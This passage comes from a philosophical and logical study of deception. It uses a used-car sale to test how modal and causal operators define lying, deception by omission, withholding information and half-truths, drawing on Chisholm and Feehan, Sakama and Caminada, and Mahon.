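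Strengthening the antecedent means adding a condition to the "if" part. From p ⊃ q we can always infer (p ∧ r) ⊃ q, but this kind of inference can fail for the effects of a lie. The seller's lie deceives the buyer, but if he had blushed while telling it, she would have suspected him. In the closest worlds where he lies and blushes, she does not believe the lie.

The selection can reflect this only if it depends on the antecedent. If the same set of worlds were used for every antecedent, and the buyer believed p in all the worlds in that set where he lies, she would also believe p in the ones where he lies and blushes. Strengthening would then hold for the "every selected world" part of the truth condition, so adding a blush could never make that part false. When the selection depends on the antecedent, adding the blush can bring in worlds that were not selected for the lie alone.

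The axiom also makes strengthening fail for a less interesting reason. Because (p ∧ r) ⇒ q implies r, it cannot follow from p ⇒ q when r is false. For example, if the seller lies without blushing and the lie succeeds, it doesn't follow that her belief is a consequence of the seller lying and blushing.

Sakama and Caminada describe deception as a form of reasoning about causation that is "inherently nonmonotonic". Reasoning is nonmonotonic when adding premises can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. In the blush example, we would conclude that the buyer believes p if we were told that the seller lied and that she usually trusts him, but we would withdraw that conclusion if we were also told that he blushed. But if the premises include LIE_ab p ⇒ B_b p, the axiom yields B_b p, and no further information about blushing can remove it. The nonmonotonic step is inferring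 from the circumstances of the sale that the belief is a consequence of the lie, and neither the axiom nor the truth condition supplies rules for that step.

Defaults are such rules, and some logicians write them with the same double arrow. Icard's *The Surprise Deception Paradox* uses φ ⇒ ψ to mean that φ is normally accompanied by ψ, or more exactly that worlds with φ and ψ are more plausible than worlds with φ but not ψ. It can be true both that the buyer normally believes the seller when he lies and that she normally does not when he lies and blushes. But a default can also be true on a day when he tells her nothing, or when she happens to doubt him, so it does not obey the axiom, and it does not record what a particular lie did, as the consequence operator is supposed to.

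Contraposition turns p ⊃ q into ¬q ⊃ ¬p, but it fails for ⇒. By the axiom, p ⇒ q implies that p and q are both true, whereas ¬q ⇒ ¬p implies that both are false, so the second is false whenever the first is true. For example, if the buyer's belief is a consequence of the lie, then the lie was told and the buyer has the belief, so the absence of the lie cannot be a consequence of the absence of the belief.

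Transitivity lets us infer p ⇒ r from p ⇒ q and q ⇒ r. The "but for" clause blocks this inference in the following case. The buyer arrives believing that the gearbox is sound. A mechanic in the next bay shouts that it is failing. The seller laughs and tells her that the mechanic is joking and the gearbox is fine, and she goes on believing that it is sound.

- The seller's lie is a consequence of the shout, since without the shout he would have had no reason to tell it.
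- Her continued belief is a consequence of the lie, since after the shout she would have lost the belief if he had said nothing.
- Her continued belief is not a consequence of the shout, since without the shout she would have kept it anyway.

If ⇒ were transitive, the mechanic's honest warning would be a cause of the buyer's false belief, so it is better to give up transitivity. A definition that covers deception through a third person, such as a brother whom the seller has misled, must then explicitly require that the buyer's belief depends on the original lie, because this doesn't follow from each link in the chain holding.

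The example also assumes that events before the lie, including the shout, stay fixed when we consider what would have happened without the lie. If removing the lie also removed the shout that provoked it, the buyer would have kept her belief and the lie would have made no difference. The same rule prevents the seller's lie from counting as a consequence of the buyer's belief, because it requires that he still tells the lie in the closest worlds where she does not believe p. BIC cannot represent which event came first, so this rule has to come from outside it.

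| Inference | Material conditional (⊃) | Conjunction (∧) | ⇒ with the "but for" clause, keeping earlier events fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "p, so q" to p and q | fails | holds | holds |
| Strengthening the antecedent | holds | fails | fails |
| Contraposition | holds | fails | fails |
| Transitivity | holds | holds | fails |
| Reversal, from "p, so q" to "q, so p" | fails | holds | fails |

The clause also prevents logical truths from being consequences of anything, because they hold in every selected world. Without the clause, they would be consequences of every true sentence. Agents in BIC believe all logical truths, so the buyer's belief that the gearbox is sound or not sound would then be a consequence of the seller's lie.

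### Two sellers, one lie

The seller and his business partner, c, tell the buyer at the same moment that the gearbox is sound. Both know that it is failing, and she would have believed either of them alone. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because each cause was enough to produce the effect. In the closest worlds where the seller does not lie, the partner still does, and the buyer still believes p. Therefore LIE_ab p ⇒ B_b p is false, and LIE_cb p ⇒ B_b p is false for the same reason. The definition thus implies that neither of them deceived her, even though she has a false belief because they both lied to her.

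If the two men are treated as a team, her belief is a consequence of "the seller lies or the partner lies", because this is false only when neither lies, and then she has no opinion. Oddly, her belief is not a consequence of "the seller lies and the partner lies", because this is false if just one of them keeps quiet, and the other would still convince her. Even if the first result were enough to blame the pair, it would not show which of them deceived her.

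Sergot's version of E_a does not exempt the two men, because it also covers the outcome where both keep quiet. The "but for" clause could similarly compare the actual sale with worlds where the partner is also silent. Without a restriction, however, the comparison would include worlds where the buyer's brother never gave his opinion. The buyer might have no belief about the gearbox in those worlds, so the lie she ignored would count as a cause of her belief.

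In a more careful test, the other speaker stays silent both when the seller lies and when he does not. With the partner silent, the buyer believes p if the seller lies and has no opinion if he does not, so his lie counts as a cause of her belief. With the brother silent, a buyer who never listens to salesmen has no opinion in either case, so the lie does not count. The test still gives the wrong result for a buyer who would have listened to the seller but stopped paying attention because her brother had already convinced her. The seller's lie had no effect on her, but the test counts it because it would have worked if her brother had been silent. Philosophers call this preemption, and it differs from the case of the two sellers who speak together in the order of events.

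Because of preemption, the "but for" clause can also fail to identify a real deceiver. Suppose the seller lies and the buyer believes him, while his partner says nothing but is ready to tell her the same lie if the seller does not. She would have believed p even without the seller's lie, so the clause does not count him as deceiving her, although only he lied to her. To get the right answer, one has to compare the sale with a world where the seller does not lie and the partner stays silent, as he actually did, even though the partner would have lied if the seller had not.

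The causal models of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl are built for comparisons of this kind. Their equations represent how each fact depends on others, so one can change a fact while holding chosen others fixed. *Causal Kripke Models* (Ding, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2023) extends these models to possible worlds and adds modal operators, which brings causes and knowledge into one logic. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) defines deception itself in causal models of games. In both approaches, anyone modelling the car sale has to specify what the buyer's belief depends on, which a bare reference to "selected" worlds leaves out.

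## Eight ways to deceive, by speaking and by staying silent

A definition of deception must also specify which effects on the hearer count, whatever rule it uses to pick the worlds to compare. In the formulas so far, the effect is nearly always that the buyer believes p. Chisholm and Feehan (1977), in *The intent to deceive*, recognised four effects and two ways of being responsible for each, giving eight kinds of deception. Sakama and Caminada gave each kind a formula.

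All four effects concern a false proposition p and its true negation ¬p. The buyer can acquire the false belief that the gearbox is sound, or keep it when she might have given it up. She can lose the true belief that the gearbox is failing, or miss the chance to gain it. A seller who deceives by commission contributes causally to one of these effects, while one who deceives by omission allows it.

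Deception is positive when the buyer ends up with the false belief, and negative when she ends up without the true one. If she acquires the false belief or loses the true one, the deception is *simpliciter* ("without qualification"). If her beliefs don't change, and she still holds the false belief or still lacks the true one, it is *secundum quid* ("in a certain respect").

The formulas, as Heidenreich reports them, all have the same structure (the arrow is again best read as ⇒). The left side describes the seller's conduct. He believes that p is false, and he either tells the buyer p (C_ab p) or does not tell her ¬p (¬C_ab¬p). The right side gives the effect, B_b p for positive deception and ¬B_b¬p for negative, preceded by E_a or F_a. F_a p means that a lets p be the case, so that p continues as it was.

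| Kind | Chisholm and Feehan's description | Sakama and Caminada's formula | In the car sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, positive, simpliciter | a contributes causally to b's acquiring the false belief | (B_a¬p ∧ C_ab p) ⇒ E_aB_b p | She has no opinion. The seller says the gearbox is sound, and she believes him. |
| Commission, positive, secundum quid | a contributes causally to b's keeping the false belief | (B_a¬p ∧ C_ab p) ⇒ F_aB_b p | She thinks it is sound, then hears a grinding noise. The seller says it is sound, and she goes on thinking so. |
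| Commission, negative, simpliciter | a contributes causally to b's losing the true belief | (B_a¬p ∧ C_ab p) ⇒ E_a¬B_b¬p | Her brother has warned her that it is failing. The seller says it is sound, and she no longer knows what to think. |
| Commission, negative, secundum quid | a contributes causally to b's not gaining the true belief | (B_a¬p ∧ C_ab p) ⇒ F_a¬B_b¬p | She has no opinion and hears the noise. The seller says it is sound, and she stays undecided. |
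| Omission, positive, simpliciter | a allows b to acquire the false belief | (B_a¬p ∧ ¬C_ab¬p) ⇒ E_aB_b p | A previous owner's card in the windscreen convinces her that it is sound. The seller watches her read it and says nothing. |
| Omission, positive, secundum quid | a allows b to keep the false belief | (B_a¬p ∧ ¬C_ab¬p) ⇒ F_aB_b p | She arrives thinking it is sound. The seller says nothing. |
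| Omission, negative, simpliciter | a allows b to lose the true belief | (B_a¬p ∧ ¬C_ab¬p) ⇒ E_a¬B_b¬p | Her brother has warned her, but the card makes her unsure. The seller says nothing. |
| Omission, negative, secundum quid | a allows b to go on without the true belief | (B_a¬p ∧ ¬C_ab¬p) ⇒ F_a¬B_b¬p | She has no opinion. The seller says nothing, and she drives away without one. |

The formula ¬B_b¬p means only that the buyer does not believe the gearbox is failing. Heidenreich describes the two negative effects as ceasing not to believe something and being prevented from not believing it. That cannot be right, since someone who ceases not to believe p has started to believe it.

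Like the other definitions, these eight need ¬p added. Without it, the "true belief" that the buyer loses need only be one that the seller thinks is true. If the seller and the buyer's brother are both wrong about the gearbox, the seller who shakes her confidence has rid her of a false belief.

### Letting a belief continue

Heidenreich explains the two operators by contrast. With E_a p, a's agency changes p, and with F_a p, it allows p to continue to be what it was before. This suggests the following conditions:

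- E_a p: p was false before a acted and is true afterwards, and a is responsible for the change.
- F_a p: p was true before a acted and is still true afterwards, and a let it stay so.

In Pörn's 1977 book and in Sergot's logic, E_a does not require that what the agent brings about was false before. Sergot's two agents bring it about that the door stays shut, although it was shut all along. In that broad sense, a seller whose lie keeps the buyer from losing her belief that p also brings it about that she believes p. He would then satisfy the formula for acquiring a belief, although she acquired none. To express acquisition, E_aB_b p must require that b did not believe p before, and then E_aB_b p and F_aB_b p can never be true together.

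F_a has a separate problem in the formulas about speaking, because it requires only that the speaker let the false belief continue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm and Feehan require that the person "would have lost or given up" the belief without the deceiver's act. The encyclopedia adds a weaker alternative, that she would have been more likely to lose it. Under either condition, the act must help sustain the belief. The seller's words do this for the buyer who hears the grinding noise, but not for a buyer who has never had any doubts and nods when he repeats what she already thinks, although he lets the belief continue in both cases.

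The axiom for ⇒ does not distinguish the two sales by itself; ⇒ must also include a "but for" clause. Had the seller said nothing, the buyer who heard the noise would have given up her belief, so F_aB_b p would have been false. The buyer without doubts would have kept hers, and the seller would still have let her keep it. With this clause, F_aB_b p is a consequence of what he said in the first sale but not in the second.

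### Does a false belief always cost the buyer a true one?

Because belief is consistent, B_b p implies ¬B_b¬p. By axiom K, a buyer who believed both p and ¬p would also believe ⊥, which axiom D excludes. The converse fails, because an undecided buyer believes neither. Anyone with the false belief therefore lacks the true one. It does not follow that all positive deception is also negative deception, because the definitions concern how the buyer came to be in that state, and this can differ for the two effects. The table lists every way she can end up without the true belief. A new effect requires E_a, and a continuing one requires F_a.

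| Before | After | B_b p is | ¬B_b¬p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| believes it is failing | believes it is sound | new | new |
| undecided | believes it is sound | new | continuing |
| believes it is sound | believes it is sound | continuing | continuing |
| believes it is failing | undecided | false | new |
| undecided | undecided | false | continuing |
| believes it is sound | undecided | false | continuing |

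The typical victim of a lie is undecided beforehand and mistaken afterwards. The seller brings about the buyer's false belief that p, but he does not bring about her lack of the true belief that ¬p, since she never had it. So E_aB_b p does not imply E_a¬B_b¬p. Both hold only when the buyer first believes ¬p and the seller persuades her of p instead.

Perhaps the seller at least lets the buyer's lack of the true belief continue, so that positive deception simpliciter would imply negative deception secundum quid. Whether this follows depends on ⇒. If p ⇒ q only requires q to hold in every selected world, then anything that necessarily accompanies the false belief is also a consequence of the lie. If ⇒ also includes the "but for" clause, the inference fails. Suppose the buyer had no plans to have the car inspected and nobody else would have told her about the gearbox. She would have lacked the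 true belief even without the lie, so the lie caused her false belief but not her lack of the true one. If she had instead cancelled an inspection because of what the seller said, the lie would have caused both.

The "but for" clause fits Chisholm and Feehan's account better here, because nobody can prevent a person from gaining a belief that she was never going to gain. With this clause, positive and negative deception are separate categories that often overlap, even though the false belief always excludes the true one.

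### Other consequences of the formulas

According to Sakama and colleagues, the 2010 paper investigates the formal properties of the eight kinds of deception and how they relate to lying. Several properties follow quickly from the formulas, given the axiom for ⇒, the axioms of BIC and the assumption that F_a p, like E_a p, implies p.

All eight kinds of deception require success, again by the axiom for ⇒, so a lie that the mechanic sees through satisfies neither positive formula for commission.

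Nobody can deceive himself in any of the eight ways. If a and b are the same agent, every formula implies B_a¬p. The positive formulas also imply B_a p, which makes his beliefs inconsistent, and the negative ones imply ¬B_a¬p, which contradicts B_a¬p. To rule out lying to oneself as well, Sakama and colleagues need an additional assumption, "rational balance", that people who believe something do not intend to stop believing it. A man who knew the gearbox was failing and gradually persuaded himself that it was sound seems to have deceived himself. The formulas can't describe his case because he held the two beliefs at different times, and they don't specify when a belief is held.

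The definitions also rule out deception about pure logic. If p is a logical truth, no seller with consistent beliefs believes ¬p. If p is a contradiction, he cannot communicate p, and he cannot fail to communicate ¬p, because agents in BIC communicate all logical truths. Another effect of logical omniscience, then, is that the definitions exclude a seller who gets a buyer to accept contract terms that contradict one another, although real buyers do overlook such contradictions.

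BIC has the less welcome property that an ordinary successful lie can be deception by commission and by omission at once. Nobody in BIC communicates both p and ¬p, so C_ab p implies ¬C_ab¬p. A seller who says that the gearbox is sound therefore does not tell the buyer that it is failing, and his conduct also fits the left-hand side of the omission formulas. If the buyer would have believed an admission of the fault, her false belief is also a consequence of his not making one. Adding ¬C_ab p to the omission formulas prevents this overlap by requiring the seller to be silent about p altogether.

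### Intended deception and lying

Heidenreich reports each definition in two versions, one without any intention and one with I_aB_b p added. For the four kinds of commission, the addition turns the seller's conduct into

B_a¬p ∧ C_ab p ∧ I_aB_b p

which is the definition of a lie. Intended deception by commission therefore implies lying, whichever of the four effects it has. The implication also holds if the intention is a separate condition outside the causal claim. Lying does not imply intended deception, since a lie may have no effect. The same addition turns the conduct in the omission formulas into withholding information.

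Without the intention clause, a seller can deceive by commission without lying in the sense of BIC. Suppose he tells the buyer that the gearbox is sound, but only because his boss is within earshot, and he is sure she already knows it is not. In fact she does not know, and she believes him. He communicated what he believed false, and she is mistaken because of it, but he never intended her to believe it. Carson, Saul and Fallis, who do not think a lie requires an intention to deceive, could still call his statement a lie.

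The added clause suits positive deception better than negative. I_aB_b p says that the seller intends the buyer to believe the gearbox is sound, but negative deception requires only that she not believe it is failing. A seller may want only that. If the buyer's brother has warned her, the seller may know that he cannot convince her the gearbox is sound, and may say that it is just to make her doubt the warning. If he succeeds, this looks like deliberate negative deception, yet I_aB_b p is false.

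The matching intention, I_a¬B_b¬p, is weaker than I_aB_b p. Since B_b p ⊃ ¬B_b¬p is a theorem and agents in BIC intend every theorem, I_aB_b p implies I_a¬B_b¬p by axiom K for intention. The seller who only wants to create doubt has the weaker intention but not the stronger one.

The stronger clause also covers a seller who wanted to convince the buyer but only confused her. He satisfies the intended version of negative deception simpliciter. Sakama and colleagues write that deception succeeds when a dishonest act brings the hearer's beliefs into line with the speaker's intention. By that standard the seller has failed, so the intended versions of negative deception should have I_a¬B_b¬p in place of I_aB_b p.

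### Tricks without a false statement

Even the versions without an intention are narrower than Chisholm and Feehan's list. Under the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws from their article, anyone who causes or allows one of the four effects deceives, whatever they believe. That definition would cover the seller's assistant who mistakenly thinks the gearbox is sound and tells the buyer so. None of the eight formulas covers the assistant, because they all require the deceiver to believe that p is false (B_a¬p).

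The definition would also cover people who cause a misunderstanding. In the encyclopedia's example, Steffi correctly tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. No formula for commission applies to her, because she did not communicate that the talk was about C. S. Lewis.

Most philosophers would accept leaving out these two cases, since they hold that deceiving is intentional. A more important restriction is that the commission formulas require the deceiver to communicate p itself. The encyclopedia illustrates negative deception by commission with someone who distracts a forgetful person so that they lose a memory for good, and with someone who hides part of a newspaper to keep a reader from learning about an earthquake. Neither deceiver communicates anything false. Similarly, a seller who turns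 up the car radio to drown out the grinding does not communicate p, so C_ab p is false and he satisfies none of the commission formulas.

A seller who deceives by doing something, such as showing the buyer a genuine service receipt, may also satisfy a formula for omission, because he has not told her that the gearbox is failing and she would have believed him if he had. He would then fall into the same category as sellers who keep quiet.

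Heidenreich sees an advantage in having both sets of formulas, because philosophers do not require a deceiver to make a statement, and a classification with C_ab p in one half and ¬C_ab¬p in the other applies whether or not the deceiver makes one. That is a fair defence of the eight formulas as a group, since together they cover the radio and the receipt. But it does not justify the classification, because Chisholm and Feehan distinguish doing something from not doing it, whereas the formulas distinguish communicating p from failing to communicate ¬p.

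A more faithful formula for commission would mention an arbitrary action:

(B_a¬p ∧ E_a m) ⇒ E_aB_b p

Here m is anything the seller brings about, such as that the radio is loud, that the receipt is in her hand, or that he has told her p. This would also cover a seller who gives her a drug that makes her believe p, so it would need the evidence condition. Heidenreich finds that this is the only requirement missing from all eight definitions.

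### Allowing a belief and bringing it about

When the buyer believes the card in the windscreen and the seller keeps quiet, Chisholm and Feehan describe him as *allowing* her to acquire the belief. In Sakama and Caminada's formula, the consequence of his silence is E_aB_b p. By the axiom for ⇒, he therefore *brings it about* that she believes the gearbox is sound, though he neither wrote the card nor spoke.

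F_a looks like the natural way to express "allows", since its reading is "lets it be the case that". But the formulas use F_a to mark that a belief is an old one, whether the seller spoke or not:

| | The buyer's belief is new | She already had the belief |
|---|---|---|
| The seller contributes to it by speaking | E_aB_b p | F_aB_b p |
| The seller allows it by keeping quiet | E_aB_b p | F_aB_b p |

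The two rows are identical. The difference between causing and allowing now appears to the left of the arrow, as the difference between telling the buyer p and not telling her ¬p.

One can defend this with Sergot's logic. If the buyer would have trusted the seller over the card, and nobody else could have corrected her, then his silence guarantees her belief and so brings it about. Allowing would then be one way of causing, and Chisholm and Feehan's two lists would differ only in the means.

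The guarantee disappears if the mechanic in the next bay might have spoken up. E_aB_b p is then false even if the mechanic in fact says nothing, and so is the formula for deception by omission. Yet the seller has allowed the buyer to acquire a false belief that he could have prevented. Chisholm and Feehan's wording plainly covers this case, so "brings about" is too strong for omissions. Heidenreich's gloss on E_a, that the agent is the "decisive factor", does not fit the silent seller either, since the card convinced her.

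Refraining comes closer to allowing. With the earlier formula for it, E_a¬E_a¬B_b p, deception by omission could become:

(B_a¬p ∧ ¬C_ab p ∧ ¬C_ab¬p) ⇒ (B_b p ∧ E_a¬E_a¬B_b p)

The seller says nothing about the gearbox, and as a consequence the buyer believes p, which the seller refrains from preventing. This holds even if the mechanic might have spoken, as long as he did not and would not have if the seller had admitted the fault. The buyer's belief is a consequence of the seller's silence only in the sense that she would not have held it if he had spoken. This does not imply that he produced the belief, and the same analysis may also apply to silent bystanders who could have told her.

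The later, simpler definitions by Sakama and colleagues (2014) omit E_a, F_a and what the hearer believed beforehand. They therefore do not distinguish between simpliciter and secundum quid, and ⇒ alone expresses the causal claim, for silence as well as for speech.

Some silences do produce beliefs in the full sense. Fallis argues in *Lying and omissions* that not speaking may amount to lying if it can be construed as a communication. The buyer might say, "Stop me if I get anything wrong", and list the gearbox among the parts in good order. If the seller lets her finish, he has communicated p. His silence then belongs with commission, because C_ab covers any method of informing. Like a spoken lie, it can have E_aB_b p as its consequence.

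The seller who merely watches her read the card has communicated nothing. Lycan, in *The morality of deception*, accepts that people can deceive by staying silent in some contexts, but finds "a large and principled break" in the supposed scale from outright lying down to not disclosing. If that break exists, formulas that put the same E_aB_b p after a lie and after a silence make the two look more alike than they are.

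### Losing the truth without gaining a falsehood

Four of the eight kinds are negative, and it is doubtful whether they are deception. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mahon objects that negative deception leaves a person ignorant rather than mistaken, since she neither acquires a false belief nor keeps one. Someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is does not believe that it is Riga. Mahon also cites the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, in which the company Lacuna erases its clients' memories of past relationships, which makes them forget but does not deceive them. Chisholm and Feehan themselves concede that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception.

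The objection is hardest to accept when the seller tells a lie. The buyer arrives with her brother's correct warning, the seller says that the gearbox is sound, and she leaves not knowing what to think. He has used the usual means of deceiving, and he has cost her the truth. Sakama and Caminada could reply that she has been deceived about something else, namely what the seller believes. Their positive formula applies once B_a p takes the place of p:

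1. The seller believes ¬p, so by consistency he does not believe p.
2. By axiom 5, he believes that he does not believe p, which is B_a¬B_a p.
3. Sakama and colleagues describe a common assumption of speech act theory, that communicating p also communicates that one believes p. If it holds here, C_abB_a p is true.
4. If the buyer takes him to be sincere as a result, she acquires the belief B_a p, which is false.

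She is then a victim of positive deception simpliciter about the seller's opinion, even though she is undecided about the gearbox. Mahon could accept this, because she now has a false belief. The reply does not work if she also doubts the seller's honesty. In that case she has no false belief about his opinion either, and it seems better to say that he tried to deceive her but only confused her.

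It is no help at all with silence, because a seller who communicates nothing about the gearbox expresses no opinion of it. The weakest kind on the list, in which he allows the buyer to go on without the true belief, also covers far too much. Suppose he knows that the previous owner kept a dog. The buyer has never thought about it, and he does not bring it up, though she would have believed him if he had. With "the previous owner did not keep a dog" for p, the formula is true:

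(B_a¬p ∧ ¬C_ab¬p) ⇒ F_a¬B_b¬p

He has therefore deceived her about the dog, and about almost everything else that he knows, she does not, and he leaves unmentioned.

Adding I_aB_b p rules out the dog example, since the seller does not intend the buyer to believe that there was no dog. In the remaining case, he intends her to believe a falsehood but leaves her with no opinion, which is a failed attempt to deceive. With the weaker intention, I_a¬B_b¬p, he intends to keep her from learning the truth and succeeds, so he has kept a secret. This may be wrong when the secret is a failing gearbox, but she has not been misled.

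Mahon's objection therefore succeeds against negative deception by silence, and against negative deception by lying when the buyer forms no false belief about the seller. Sakama and Caminada seem to have later adopted a similar view. Their 2014 paper with Herzig treats deception as an act by which one person causes another to have a false belief, and all four of its definitions, including the one for withholding information, require the hearer to end up believing something.

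## Withholding information, half-truths and the duty to speak

A seller who keeps quiet tells no lie, so a causal definition of his deception needs a different formula to the left of ⇒. Sakama and colleagues supply one. An agent a withholds the information that p from b when this is true:

¬C_ab p ∧ B_a p ∧ I_a¬B_b p

In words, a believes p, does not communicate it to b, and intends that b not believe it. Their example is a job applicant who does not tell the employer about a criminal record. In the car sale, the seller withholds ¬p (the gearbox is failing), so the formula becomes ¬C_ab¬p ∧ B_a¬p ∧ I_a¬B_b¬p, or WI_ab¬p for short.

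The third clause separates withholding from forgetting. In BIC, even a seller who forgot about the gearbox intends not to mention it. But intending not to say something is different from intending that the hearer not believe it, and no axiom of BIC lets us derive one from the other, so the forgetful seller does not count as withholding information.

The formula does not distinguish withholding from concealing. Thomas Carson, whose account Sakama and colleagues follow, says that a person withholds information by failing to offer it and conceals it by doing something to hide it. A seller who turns up the radio to drown out the grinding conceals the fault, but he also satisfies all three clauses of the formula, because he doesn't tell the buyer about the fault and intends to keep her from finding out.

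### Half-truths

John wants to marry Mary. He tells her, truthfully, that he has a permanent position at a company, and she concludes that he will have a stable income. John knows that the company is almost bankrupt and does not say so. Sakama and colleagues call this a half-truth, and define it for a statement q and a false conclusion p by joining these clauses with "and":

| Clause | John and Mary |
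|---|---|
| C_ab q ∧ B_a q ∧ I_aB_b q | John believes he has a permanent position, says so, and means Mary to believe it. |
| ¬B_aB_b p | He does not think she already believes he will have a stable income. |
| B_aB_b(q ⊃ p) | He thinks she believes that if he has a permanent position, he will have a stable income. |
| B_a¬p ∧ ¬C_ab¬p | He believes he will not have a stable income and does not tell her. |
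| I_aB_b p | He intends her to believe that he will. |

The whole formula is HT_ab(q, p). It also fits the service receipt, where q is "the car has had a recent service" and p is "the gearbox is sound", because handing over a document is a way of communicating.

The conditional in the third clause causes trouble. Suppose John also tells Mary, sincerely, that the company is almost bankrupt. She would no longer expect a stable income, and Sakama and colleagues accept that adding a sincere statement to a half-truth need not produce another half-truth. Their formula implies that it does. With r for the bankruptcy:

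1. John sincerely communicates q and sincerely communicates r, so he sincerely communicates q ∧ r.
2. q ⊃ p logically implies (q ∧ r) ⊃ p, so B_aB_b(q ⊃ p) implies B_aB_b((q ∧ r) ⊃ p).
3. The remaining clauses do not mention q, so they still hold.

HT_ab(q ∧ r, p) follows, so John counts as having told a half-truth even though he has told Mary everything that matters. The material conditional always allows strengthening the antecedent, whereas Mary expects that people with permanent positions *normally* have stable incomes. A default would represent this expectation better.

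Another difficulty is that the formula describes a single moment. If John believed that Mary believed him about the position, then by axiom K he would believe that she expected a stable income, which the second clause rules out. So nobody in BIC can tell a half-truth while thinking the hearer believes it. The second clause makes sense only as a description of John's beliefs before he speaks. It also excludes a seller who shows the receipt to a buyer he knows is already convinced, to keep her from having second thoughts.

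For the same reason, Sakama and colleagues are wrong to say that a logical truth can serve as a half-truth. If q is a logical truth, q ⊃ p is equivalent to p, so the third clause becomes "a believes that b believes p", which contradicts the second.

### The four definitions of success

None of these formulas requires the hearer to believe anything. Sakama and colleagues turn each into a definition of deception by adding ⇒ and a belief. They also include intentional bullshit, Harry Frankfurt's term for talk without regard to truth, which they write as C_ab p ∧ ¬B_a p ∧ ¬B_a¬p ∧ I_aB_b p and abbreviate as I-BS_ab p.

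| Kind of deception | Definition | In the car sale |
|---|---|---|
| By lying | LIE_ab p ⇒ B_b p | He knows the gearbox is failing, says it is sound, and she believes him. |
| By bullshitting | I-BS_ab p ⇒ B_b p | He has never had the gearbox checked, says it is sound, and she believes him. |
| By withholding information | WI_ab ¬p ⇒ B_b p | He does not tell her it is failing, and as a result she believes it is sound. |
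| By half-truth | HT_ab(q, p) ⇒ B_b p | He shows her the service receipt, and she concludes that the gearbox is sound. |

The kinds of conduct on the left overlap. Proposition 4.16 of the paper states that whoever lies that p withholds ¬p. The proof takes each clause of the lie in turn:

1. The liar communicates p, so he does not communicate ¬p, which gives ¬C_ab¬p.
2. He believes ¬p, which gives B_a¬p.
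3. He intends b to believe p. Because belief is consistent, this implies the weaker intention that b not believe ¬p, which gives I_a¬B_b¬p.
4. These three results together are WI_ab ¬p.

Proposition 4.24 includes the parallel result that a half-truth, HT_ab(q, p), implies withholding information, WI_ab ¬p. The half-truth formula already contains ¬C_ab¬p and B_a¬p, and step 3 supplies the intention. John therefore withholds from Mary the information that he will not have a stable income. Bullshit does not imply withholding, because the bullshitter has no belief on the matter to withhold.

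It is tempting to conclude that deception by lying implies deception by withholding, but this would require replacing a cause with something weaker that follows from it, and ⇒ does not allow that. To see why, it helps to keep the seller's belief and intention outside the causal claim, as with lies:

WI_ab ¬p ∧ (¬C_ab¬p ⇒ B_b p)

Suppose the buyer suspects that the seller has a better offer. If he praised the gearbox, she would believe him, and if he said nothing, she would stay undecided. If he told her it was failing, she would take this as a trick to get rid of her and conclude that it was sound. He lies and praises it, and she believes him. On the "but for" test, her belief is a consequence of what he said, since silence would have left her undecided. It is not a consequence of his failure to admit the fault, since she would have believed the same thing if he had admitted it. He has therefore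 deceived her by lying but not by withholding, even though he did withhold the truth when he lied. The implication from the first kind of deception to the second would hold only if ⇒ meant no more than "and".

The definition for withholding also has its own mismatch. The withholder intends only that the hearer lack a true belief, but the definition requires her to have a false one. If the employer never thinks about criminal records, the applicant gets exactly what he intended but deceives nobody. If the employer infers from his silence that he has a clean record, he has deceived her, even if he only hoped that the question would not come up. This is hard to reconcile with Sakama and colleagues' description of deception as bringing the hearer's beliefs into line with the speaker's intention.

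Their formula for withholding "with an objective" comes closer. It adds that a intends b to reach some further belief, which can be the false belief that p. But it also requires that a not believe that b already believes p, and so excludes the buyer who arrives thinking that the gearbox is sound and whom the seller knowingly leaves in error. It is simpler to change the intention clause:

¬C_ab¬p ∧ B_a¬p ∧ I_aB_b p

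The seller then intends the same false belief that his success requires.

### Everyone who could have told her

The previous owner, the mechanic in the next bay and an old rival of the buyer also know about the gearbox, and the rival hopes that she will buy the car. None of them tells her, so each satisfies ¬C_ab¬p ∧ B_a¬p. She would have believed any of them, so her false belief is a consequence of each person's silence on the "but for" test.

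When two people tell someone the same lie, either lie may be enough to deceive her, in which case neither counts as a cause of her false belief under the "but for" test. When several people who could have corrected her stay silent, every silence counts as a cause, because she would have given up the belief if any one of them had spoken.

McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, presents the general problem as a dilemma. Barry promises to water Alice's plant but does not, and the plant dies. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, did not water it either. Most people would say that Barry's omission caused the death and that Carlos's did not. But the plant would have lived if either had watered it, and it is hard to see how a promise could affect what causes what. So it seems that either no omissions are causes or vastly more of them are than anyone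 supposes.

David Lewis and Jonathan Bennett accept that there are many causes and say that mentioning most of them would be pointless. McGrath replies that people sincerely deny that Carlos's omission caused the death, rather than merely leaving it unmentioned. Helen Beebee holds that omissions explain events without causing them, and that people confuse explanation with causation. McGrath objects that, on Beebee's account of explanation, Carlos's omission explains the death just as well as Barry's does.

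The clause B_a¬p makes the problem smaller for deception by excluding everyone like Carlos, because a person who has never heard of the car has no belief about its gearbox to withhold. It does not exclude the previous owner, the mechanic or the rival.

### Intention, a counterfactual and an expectation

Requiring intention excludes some of them. The mechanic doesn't care what the buyer believes, so I_aB_b p is false of him, and the same may be true of the previous owner. The spiteful rival does intend her to believe that the gearbox is sound, but it is odd to say that he deceived her by not telephoning. Intention also doesn't determine whether a silence was a cause, since the mechanic's silence and the rival's affect the buyer in the same way.

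A counterfactual test depends on what the hearer would have believed if the silent person had spoken. It correctly excludes someone whom the buyer would not have believed, such as a competing dealer known for criticizing other people's cars. It also excludes silences that made no difference for some other reason. McGrath describes a sprinkler that Barry should have turned on but that would have broken before any water reached the plant, and finds it less clear that his omission caused the plant's death. Similarly, if the seller decides not to email the buyer an inspection report, but his email was not working anyway, he has attempted to deceive her but his silence had no effect. However, the test does not exclude a rival whom the buyer would have believed.

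An expectation explains more. Sakama and colleagues write that BIC cannot represent expectations, which is true of the expectation that someone *should* speak. But BIC can represent the buyer's prediction that the seller *would* speak:

1. She believes that if the gearbox were failing, he would tell her: B_b(¬p ⊃ C_ab¬p).
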